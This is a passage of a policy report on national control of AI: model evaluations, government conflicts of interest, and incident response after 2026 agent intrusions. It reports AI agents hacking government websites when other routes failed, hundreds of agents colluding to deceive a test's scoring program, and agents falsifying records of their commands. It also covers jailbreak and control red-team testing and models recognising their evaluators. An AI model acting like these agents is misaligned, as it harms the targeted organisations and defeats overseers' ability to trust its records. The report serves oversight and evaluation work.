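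Mistral's more recent Large 3 model scored 48 out of 100, a D, on an alignment index in EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.1 both got a C, with 61 and 58 points respectively. The index draws on the EU's AI Act and the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, so the French model did worse than two American ones by European standards.

Apertus, Switzerland's publicly funded model, is unusually open. Its developers published its weights, its training methods and the means to reconstruct its training data. According to the testing company LatticeFlow, Apertus rejected at most 21.2% of attacks without added filters, which is typical of open-weight models. With filters checking its inputs and outputs, it rejected as much as 99% and still answered almost all ordinary requests. LatticeFlow sells such services, so it benefits from showing a large improvement.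 But if the result holds, a government can make up for much of a model's weakness against attacks as long as it keeps the filters on.

*Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM RAG Deployment* (2026) examined a system that uses Apertus to answer questions based on World Bank documents. The United Nations' computing centre and EPFL, a Swiss university, ran the evaluation and called it independent, but EPFL had also helped build Apertus. In a small country, the people best able to test a national model are often its developers.

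A developer's nationality is a poor guide to how well its safeguards work. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared the cost of reliably breaking the safeguards of four leading American models and found that it varied more than a hundredfold. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that more capable models are barely more resistant to attack, and attributes the progress on safeguards to engineering effort. The UK's AI Security Institute, where Davies works, had broken the safeguards of every model it tested. A national developer could therefore have good safeguards without a frontier model, if it put enough engineering effort into them. Publishing the weights would make this harder, because Davies found open-weight models 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

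These results are mainly about misuse, not misalignment. They don't show whether a national model would conceal its actions or resist correction, so a government that wants to know would have to test its own AI for this separately.

### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

In September 2025, the United States government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 tests. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models.

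CAISI also gave AI agents ordinary tasks and tried to divert them with malicious instructions. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents running on leading American models. In the simulation, some sent fraudulent emails or passed on users' passwords. This is closer to a test of human control than a jailbreak is, because an agent that follows the malicious instructions stops working for its user.

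CAISI had an interest in the outcome, because a bad result for DeepSeek was good for American sales. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, and its tasks include helping to advance American leadership in AI. It is also the AI industry's main point of contact in the government. Evaluating Chinese models was one of its assignments under President Trump's AI Action Plan. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the results by saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

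The numbers may still be right. Chae and colleagues, who were not selling American models, also found a large Chinese model much easier to jailbreak than an American one of similar size. But CAISI's method may have exaggerated the gap. CAISI ran the models' weights locally, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so its tests left out any filters that DeepSeek adds to its online service. LatticeFlow's results for Apertus suggest that such filters can make a great difference.

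An evaluator's interests also affect which models it examines. CAISI had instructions to look for faults in Chinese AI, and it found some. A government that looked as hard for faults in its own national champion would risk embarrassing itself and helping foreign competitors. Officials could therefore be least willing to test the model that most people in their country use.

### When the state exempts itself

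Some laws that would make a government's AI answerable to outsiders exempt defence and national security uses. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company operates them. The Act therefore does not apply to a system that an intelligence service uses only to choose targets for surveillance. If the police start using the same system against ordinary crime, the Act covers that use.

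Article 3 of the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law excludes national defence entirely. Under the same article, states need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions.

Both laws exempt systems based on their purpose rather than their owner, so a foreign model used by a defence ministry is exempt too. But governments often justify national AI programmes on security grounds, and the more uses they classify as security, the less these laws cover. Parliamentary committees, military inspectors and courts may still have some power over exempt systems, but how much varies by country, and they may lack the technical staff to use it.

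Secrecy adds to the problem. A defence ministry has good reason to hide its AI's weaknesses from enemies, but this secrecy also hides them from everyone else who uses similar systems. If military testers discover that a national model falsifies its records when it runs out of time, and the ministry classifies the finding, hospitals that run the same model won't know to check for it.

The government may also both own the model and regulate it, so it wants the model to succeed but may have to delay or withdraw it. *The Sovereignty Trap* (Komaitis, Ponce de León and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments lack both the capacity and the incentive to assess the risks of sovereign AI. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress split the agency up in 1974. A government with its own AI could likewise assign its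 regulation to a body that doesn't answer to the ministry in charge of the programme.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A private supplier can sometimes limit a government's use of AI by refusing to allow certain uses. Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon barred the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". In late February he gave Anthropic three days to agree.

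Anthropic had no objection to military work in general. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the Pentagon already used Claude extensively, for example to analyse intelligence. But he refused to drop the two limits. On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic's products a risk to the military's supply chain, and three days later the Pentagon ordered their removal within 180 days.

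The Pentagon argued that a company should not make military decisions. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called the Pentagon's demand "simple" and "commonsense" and said that Anthropic's terms could endanger troops, according to Common Dreams. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance of Americans violated their rights. Anthropic's point about weapons concerns human control, because soldiers can't safely delegate a decision to an unreliable system.

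Hegseth had issued the two designations under different laws. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

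The Pentagon has a strong argument about legitimacy, because voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's executives, who might have imposed limits that most Americans would reject. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*, a summary of an article by Michael Froman, warns that companies can weaken the state's authority, but that removing their limits can leave governments with unchecked power. A supplier's refusal is also a fragile safeguard, since the Pentagon can look for another supplier that sets fewer limits.

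Still, the refusal made the Pentagon defend its position in public and in court. If the Pentagon had owned Claude, it would have had no contract to negotiate and no company could have sued over the dispute. An official who thought the model too unreliable for autonomous weapons could have objected internally, but Hegseth could have overruled the objection without anyone outside hearing of it. A state that gains national control by replacing its suppliers with its own AI loses this check, so it needs another.

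### The White House pledge

A government can also leave oversight to the companies. On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals court's ruling, President Trump and leaders of six American companies signed a voluntary accord. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, it is called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, and the companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

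The companies promised "robust internal controls", a team to prevent unintended intrusions into other people's systems, and an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), a committee of each company's board will evaluate the auditor's reports. Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that no public authority receives these reports or can punish a company that breaks the agreement.

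An outside auditor is still better than none. Görgen cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees warned managers about poor monitoring months before the break-in at Hugging Face, and that the managers replied that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. An auditor might have taken that warning to the board. But the directors could still have put the schedule first, and the accord would not have required them to tell the government or Hugging Face.

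Auditors of company accounts also report to a board committee, but a listed company must publish its auditor's opinion, and regulators can punish both the company and the auditor. The White House accord allows for something similar later, saying that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law. Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the arrangement.

The United States has more legal power over frontier developers than any other country, but in this accord it chose not to use that power. According to Rugaber and colleagues, Trump gave a reason the same day, when he promised never to stifle the technology and said that the United States was "leading by a lot". A government that sees its AI companies as a national asset in a race with China is less willing to slow them down. A middle power with its own AI company could feel the same pressure, especially if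 it had spent public money to create it.

### Censorship and surveillance

In some countries, people most need protection from the state itself. *Freedom on the Net 2025*, a survey by Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, reports that internet freedom declined worldwide for the fifteenth year in a row, with conditions worse in 27 countries and better in 17. Researchers who worked on the survey write in Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty* that it also found that state investment in AI may enable censorship and surveillance, particularly in authoritarian countries.

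China and Vietnam already require chatbots to follow the Communist Party's line on sensitive subjects, whether the developer is domestic or foreign. Thailand has a national model, Pathumma, that its developers trained to understand Thai culture. Thai law heavily restricts criticism of the monarchy, and the Just Security article predicts that developers under government pressure will build such restrictions into their models. The article also describes how Chinese police use facial recognition to track protests, and notes questions in the US Congress about apparent links between the Emirati AI company G42 and makers of spyware.

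Some of this is a forecast, and a government can also censor or spy with foreign technology. Iran's national AI platform is a clearer example of what domestic AI can add. A scientist on the project said its designers meant it to work even if Iran were completely cut off from the global internet. A government with such a system could disconnect its citizens from foreign sources of information and still offer them a chatbot.

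An AI system that censors as its owner intends is under firm human control. But censorship can make faults harder to find. If an AI agent wrongly stops people's pensions, pensioners, journalists and local charities will probably notice first. In a country where criticism of the government can lead to prison, they may keep quiet, and officials may not learn of the fault for months.

Censorship could also confuse the people who test a model. In a November 2025 experiment described in the Just Security article, DeepSeek's chatbot had more information about labour organising in China than Gemini or ChatGPT, but suppressed it more aggressively. Testers would normally treat a model withholding information it has as a warning sign, but if the developers trained it to withhold some things, testers must work out which omissions were intended.

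### Foreign systems can be harder still to inspect

Supporters of national AI can reply that a foreign supplier often reveals even less. According to Görgen, an OpenAI agent broke into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Days later it published a list of incidents that omitted the case. If the developer had been Australian, the government would have found it easier to set a deadline for such reports and to search the company's records.

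The reply is convincing when the alternative is a closed foreign model, because the customer can't examine the weights, the training records or the supplier's logs. A government can at least compel a domestic developer to show them. Yet the American government fared little better than Australia, even though OpenAI is an American company. OpenAI's agents also got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI didn't notice the intrusions, and researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found them.

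The oversight argument for domestic AI is weaker when the foreign model is open. CAISI, a US agency, could test the weights of China's DeepSeek on its own computers without the company's permission, even though the two governments are rivals. With Apertus, a Swiss model, outsiders can also study how the developers trained it. A health ministry in Kenya could therefore learn more about Apertus than about a model from a Kenyan company that kept its weights and training data secret.

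## What does independent national evaluation contribute?

Independent evaluation is the testing of an AI system by a body that neither built it nor profits from it. It is the clearest case of a measure that serves both national control and human control. A government with its own testers doesn't have to rely on a supplier's claims about a model, so it is better placed to buy, regulate or refuse AI. If the testers find that the model falsifies records or resists correction, the developer can try to repair it before people depend on it. A government can test domestic and foreign models this way without having a frontier model of its own.

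### How an evaluation works

Suppose a foreign company is about to release an AI agent for bookkeeping, and a national institute has three weeks to test it. The institute must first agree with the company on access. With an ordinary customer account, its testers could only send the agent tasks and read the answers. If the agent refused to help with a cyberattack, they could not tell whether it lacked the skill or a filter had blocked the request. They would learn much more if they could also read the agent's written reasoning and use a version without safeguards.

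The testers then measure what the agent could do if it tried. *Updates on AISI's work*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes several such tests. RepliBench covers the skills an AI would need to copy itself to other computers. SandboxEscapeBench checks whether an agent can break out of a sandbox, the closed environment in which testers run it. AISI also measures how far a model gets through a long cyberattack on simulated computer networks.

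Evaluation results depend on how much computing power testers allow, because an agent that fails after ten minutes might succeed after ten hours. AISI warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests can understate a model's cyber capabilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

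Capability tests don't show whether an agent will misbehave without being asked to, so testers give it ordinary work with an opportunity to cheat. In the bookkeeping example, they could leave out a receipt and see whether the agent reports that it is missing or invents one. Rare behaviour takes many trials to find. If the agent invents a receipt once in every 1,000 such tasks, 100 trials have less than a 10% chance of catching it, and testers would need about 3,000 trials for a 95% chance. At that rate, an agent that handled a million of these tasks a day would invent 1,000 receipts a day.

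Testers examine the safeguards by attacking them. AISI has developed an automated method that finds universal jailbreaks (ones that work for many different requests) even in the best-defended systems. Its Control Red Team attacks the monitors that AI companies use to watch their own agents.

The tests can be faulty too. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government evaluation bodies, includes debugging as a separate step in its guide to best practice. If a file that the task requires is missing, the testers can learn nothing about the agent's ability from its failure.

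The institute can then tell the company in confidence how to reproduce any faults, and publish its results with a description of the access and computing power it had. If the agent invented receipts in 12 of 400 trials, the company could retrain it, require a person to approve its entries or delay the release. The testers would then need to test it again with new tasks. The government could keep the agent out of its tax office in the meantime. Even if the testers found no faults, the agent might still have some that their tests did not cover.

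### The British institute's record

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Leading companies also let it test models before release. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that the institute had tested more than 30 systems by then.

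With so many tests over several years, the AI Security Institute can measure how quickly AI is improving. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models in 2023 could do cybersecurity tasks at the level of an apprentice with less than a year of experience. In 2025 models began to complete tasks that typically require ten or more years of experience. Models' success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%.

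AISI has also measured how long dangerous skills take to reach models that anyone can download. In 2026 it found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government can use such figures to estimate how much time its hospitals and power companies have to fix their software.

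AISI's findings about model behaviour have become more worrying. In December 2025 the UK government said that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. In July 2026 the institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In September it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. In these attacks, the attacker tampers with software that the real target will later install. AISI's tests changed over this period, so the results don't give a rate of increase, but they show that a government can find such behaviour itself.

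It is harder to tell how much difference the findings make. AISI says its close relations with companies let it support their safety decisions, but its published results give much more detail about what models did in tests than about what developers changed afterwards.

### How other evaluation bodies compare

In 2024 the American centre, CAISI, then under an earlier name, also tested unreleased models, jointly with the British institute: OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI is a testing and standards body, not a regulator, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. An American finding can therefore lead to action more easily than a British one.

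The European Union's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If the documents don't show whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can require access to the model and have it tested. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act excludes research and testing done before a model reaches the market, so it gives the AI Office no clear right to examine an experimental model like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

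The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but that figure included lawyers, economists and administrators, so it isn't comparable with the number of technical staff at AISI. The office does have some testers. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), it was one of three bodies that ran the cybersecurity tests in an international exercise.

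Newer institutes are smaller. In 2024, Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year, which is less than a tenth of AISI's annual funding. Australia's institute signed an agreement with AISI in May 2026 to share research findings and work together on evaluation methods. An institute too small to test every new model can still be useful. For example, it could give companies a better place to report incidents than the public mailbox that OpenAI used to notify Australia.

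### What the joint tests showed

National institutes can share the work of evaluation. The AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES): Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, has since refocused on the science of evaluation. The network has published three joint tests.

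The first joint test, in November 2024, was a pilot in which several institutes tried to test a model in the same way. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes concluded that small differences in method can change the results a lot. For example, if one institute lets a model try each problem once and another gives it five attempts, the second may report a much more capable model. Two governments could then disagree about how dangerous a model is even if neither made a mistake.

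In February 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes compared a model's answers in different languages. Speakers of each language and an automated grader checked the answers. Australia also ran the tests in Mandarin, and Japan in Japanese, to find out whether the computer set-up affected the results. The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* acknowledges that the reported results come from a single run in each language and that some languages had few human reviewers.

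The network's third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. NAAIMES's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) says the exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The AI Security Institute names nine participants, not including the United States. Agents were only marginally safer in English than in other languages.

An agent that is unsafe in every language also shows little difference between them, so this last result doesn't show that agents are safe. It does suggest that faults found in one country will often matter in others, but countries still need testers who speak their own languages. A Kenyan tester can tell whether an agent has understood a request in Swahili, while a British tester might mistake a misunderstanding for a refusal.

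### Can a country evaluate well without having built a frontier model?

Evaluation costs far less than building a frontier model. The budget of South Korea's planned frontier programme would fund AISI for more than 30 years. Testers need enough computing power to run a model many times, but not to train one. They also need secure computers, access to the models and staff who can design tests and recognise misleading results.

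AISI does good work although the British government has never built a frontier model, so a country can evaluate these models without building one. But it may still need to hire people who have worked for companies that did, as AISI has. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and its chief technology officer led OpenAI's governance team. Sceptics can therefore still argue that people who have never trained a frontier model won't know where to look for its faults.

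That experience matters more for some questions than for others. Testers don't need to know how a developer trained an agent to discover that it invents receipts. To explain why it does so, they may need the training records and someone who understands them.

A country can gain some of this experience cheaply by training small models with deliberate faults. AISI has run an "auditing game" in which one team prepares models that deliberately underperform, known as sandbagging, and another team tries to identify them. AISI used the game to compare ten detection methods. Such exercises also show a government how good its testers are before it relies on them.

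### What outside investigators found in 2026

Outside evaluators can find things that a developer's own staff have missed. Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026), in *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, report that outsiders uncovered many of the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, some of which the company had failed to notice for months. By mid-September the company had found roughly two dozen incidents, according to one person they spoke to, and the number was still rising as staff searched its logs.

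Transluce made its discoveries without access to OpenAI's systems. It examined the public records of urlquery.net, a security service that opens web addresses for its users and reports what it finds. Agents had been using the service to reach data they couldn't get directly. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) collects about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents. The earliest date from November 2025, but the evidence is stronger from March 2026.

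On 6 March, for example, an agent tried to get Thai drug enforcement statistics. It requested the data directly, then tried a service that turns web pages into text, and finally put a small program into a web address. In May and June, agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, the data platform Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Transluce linked the last two attempts to a group of agents that OpenAI had confirmed were its own.

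None of the three hacking attempts appears to have succeeded, although the public records are incomplete. The attempts matter because the agents were doing ordinary research and turned to hacking only when other methods failed. An institute that looked for such behaviour only in cybersecurity tests would have missed it.

A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described agents' failed attacks on the websites of the US Department of Education and of Library and Archives Canada. Agents had also used aggressive methods to collect data from other American government sites, including the Commerce Department and Securities and Exchange Commission sites mentioned in section 6. Transluce found no case in these records where the agents obtained anything that wasn't already public. It also could not tell from the records what OpenAI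 already knew.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, had much better access. Two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could deceive it. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test.

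The agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts, the investigators found that an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command from the one it ran. These attempts were small and obvious, but they are a warning to any evaluator who relies on an agent's transcript.

OpenAI limited what the investigators could examine. Fortune (2026) points out that they covered only about a week and could not look into a separate break-in at OpenAI's own systems. Their scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

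Still, asking for more helped. The original plan was a two-day visit to review transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them many more transcripts, about 1,300 in total. Three people could not read them all, so they relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that also ran about 5% of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues found many errors in these agents' work and could not rule out that the agents had deceived them.

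Even a thorough investigation of one company would leave gaps. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out that failures spread between companies and countries, and that each sees too few incidents to spot all the new patterns. Transluce found part of its evidence of American agents' attempts on Canadian and American sites in a Portuguese web archive. Volunteers writing for Transluce's *Incident Investigations* have reported that agents using the Chinese models MiniMax and GLM and the American model Grok tried to get around restrictions on a US government website. An Australian institute that knew only about attacks on Australia could mistake a general problem for a local one. National bodies could correct this by sharing reports of incidents, including failed attempts, in a common format.

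### What limits evaluation, and what would help

A country without a frontier developer usually depends on foreign companies' goodwill for early access to models. AISI's work with Anthropic and OpenAI is voluntary, and the US government can also interfere with it. The export order of June 2026, for example, had no general exception for foreign safety testers. Governments could ask the United States to exempt recognised evaluators from any future order. They could also make access a condition of selling a model in their country, which would be more effective if several did it together. They can evaluate open-weight models without anyone's permission.

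Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In an experiment AISI described in April 2026, a sandboxed agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of the agent's human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research, despite AISI's precautions. The experiment did not establish that the agent behaved better because it knew who was testing it, but a misaligned agent could. Testers can make their tests look more like ordinary work and compare the results with logs from real use. They should also keep their records where the agent can't alter them.

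However, more realistic tests can be more dangerous. During a routine cyber test in 2026, agents that AISI was testing took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack. Willison (2026) describes another case, in which the testing company Irregular gave a fictional target a name that happened to match a real website. Because the test was mistakenly connected to the internet, an OpenAI model broke into the real site. Testers can reduce this risk by physically disconnecting the test environment from the internet and having another team try to break out of it before the agent does. AISI has since tightened its security but says more remains to be done.

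National rivalry can distort which models an institute tests and how it presents the results. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek raised this concern, and its parent agency, NIST (2026), says CAISI will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network. Other countries have interests too, especially those with a national model to protect. A government could require its institute to give domestic and foreign models the same tests and publish the methods. An institute in a country with no stake in either model could then repeat the tests. If Singapore and Kenya got the same result as CAISI for a Chinese model, the finding would be much harder to dismiss as American propaganda.

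A finding also changes little if nobody has to act on it. OpenAI announced stricter controls on 18 August, but Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, notes that Transluce found signs of similar activity until at least 16 September. Transluce could publish its findings, but it could not make OpenAI investigate. Even publishing can be awkward for evaluators who depend on a company's cooperation. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but they admit they considered whether their report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

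A law could let a public body, rather than the company, decide the scope of an investigation after a serious incident. It could also require developers to respond to an institute's findings by a deadline. Section 8 covers emergency powers to stop a system. Even without new laws, a government can decide in advance how test results will affect its own purchases. Before testing the bookkeeping agent, for example, it could announce that the tax office won't use any agent that invents receipts in more than one trial in 1,000. The company would then know what to fix, and officials would find it harder to lower the standard after they had grown to like the product.

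## What can a government do at home when an AI system gets out of control?

When an AI system gets out of control, a government can secure its own computers, order shutdowns within its borders and keep essential services running. But first it has to find out that something has gone wrong. The OpenAI agent mentioned in section 6 broke into an Australian Medicare website in June 2026, and the Australian government didn't learn of it for 12 weeks.

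### The Medicare intrusion

The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not plan to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. It was asked to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's account. The agent was meant to use published statistics, but had trouble finding the figure and discovered a way into the non-public part of Medicare's statistics portal. There it ran commands, copied internal files and credentials, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

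OpenAI's models also obtained technical information from a crime statistics agency in New South Wales and used an exposed access key to query a reporting system at Victoria's health department.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) adds when officials contacted the cyber agency and OpenAI. In Australian time, the main events were these:

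| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal. |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the intrusion. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox where Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, receives tip-offs from the public. |
| 11 September | Staff see the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived. |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the security flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency. |
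| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. |
| 22 September | Services Australia contacts OpenAI for details for the first time. |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's disclosure is in the news. |

CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that the government then ordered departments to check their outdated computer systems. The government also commissioned a rapid review, and on 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations but kept the full report secret. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for reporting incidents too slowly or refusing independent checks of their models. The government is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that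 don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm.

Albanese called the direct consequences minor, which seems fair. The case helps distinguish four things a state must be able to do: detect an incident, receive a report of it, stop the system, and keep public services running in the meantime.

### Detecting an incident

There is no sign that anyone in the Australian government noticed the intrusion before OpenAI's email. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about the attack on Hugging Face. Another OpenAI agent had entered the Medicare portal five weeks before that notice.

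To detect such an intrusion itself, a state needs logs from its own systems and people who can recognise suspicious activity in them. Such activity can be hard to recognise. For example, the New South Wales crime agency's public mapping tool gives credentials to every visitor's browser, so some of the model's requests may have looked like ordinary use.

A state that owned an AI developer would have access to the other half of the evidence, the records of what the agent did. OpenAI had those records all along but didn't find the intrusion until about eight weeks later, in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" that it began because of the Hugging Face attack. To find an intrusion, a state-owned developer would also have to search its records, and it would need a reason to do so.

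In SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'*, experts said after the Hugging Face attack that Australia needs better control of its own AI to prevent such attacks. According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, however, the Australian government told its agencies that they don't need the most advanced models to stay protected and should first fix long-neglected weaknesses. The government's advice fits the Medicare case better, because the agent got in through an ordinary website flaw. AI can help defenders find such flaws and analyse attacks, but a country can get that help from an open-weight model, as Hugging Face did.

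A public body can learn about an incident before the developer does. When Britain's AI Security Institute reported that an agent had used fake identities during a test, Anthropic said it was working with the institute to get more details, according to the news agency AAP.

### Receiving a report

OpenAI took four weeks to tell Australia what it had recorded by 12 August. It later said it had wanted to finish its investigation first but should have shared its early findings. Its email to Australia also wrongly said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. In a statement on 28 September, the company said the model had retrieved some. The agency that receives a report therefore needs to ask questions quickly, and Services Australia took 12 days to do so.

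A legal deadline would shorten the first delay. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives the companies that signed it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models. If that deadline had applied here, Australia would have heard by 17 August, more than three weeks sooner. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the law mainly covers incidents that injure people or involve a catastrophic risk, so it would probably not have applied to the Medicare intrusion.

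Australia doesn't yet have a deadline for reporting AI incidents. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the review recommends only that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, although the Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) suggests that a deadline is certain. Legislation is due in 2027.

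A deadline for companies would not have shortened the nine days it took for OpenAI's email to reach the prime minister's office. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), by the research institute RAND, treats escalation as a separate stage of the response, between detection and containment. Governments and developers have to agree beforehand which warning signs are serious and who must act on them. For Australia, this could be as simple as a phone number that someone answers at night and a rule that any report of an AI agent inside a government system goes to the national cyber agency within an hour.

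A reporting deadline is easier to enforce against a domestic company, as section 6 noted, but a government can impose the same duty on any foreign company that sells AI in its country. The duty does not help if a company hasn't noticed the incident.

### Who can order a shutdown?

By September Australia probably had nothing left to stop, since OpenAI had found no sign that the agent kept its access to the portal. If the agent had still been active, Services Australia could have taken the portal offline, but only OpenAI could have stopped the agent.

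Few laws make clear who may shut down an AI system in an emergency. In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have let ministers create a shutdown power through regulations. According to the text the campaign group ControlAI published in *Alex Sobel's amendment*, a minister could then have ordered the shutdown of a data centre, or only of an AI system in it, during "an AI security or operational emergency". To be able to act within hours, ministers would have had to write the regulations before an emergency.

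In the House of Lords, Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers. The government rejected the idea in September, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", according to *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by rogue AI* (Lloyd, 2026). Ministers do have broader powers. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, they can make temporary emergency regulations when there is a threat of serious damage and existing law isn't enough. The bill, as introduced in 2025, would also let them direct regulated organisations to act against threats to national security. Neither power was designed for AI, so officials might lose time working out whether it applied.

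The bill covers data centres partly according to how much power their computers can draw. Baroness Kidron proposed letting the regulator, Ofcom, also include smaller ones whose failure would seriously affect the economy or daily life, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). This could matter for AI because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so an emergency power limited to the largest data centres might miss one running a dangerous system.

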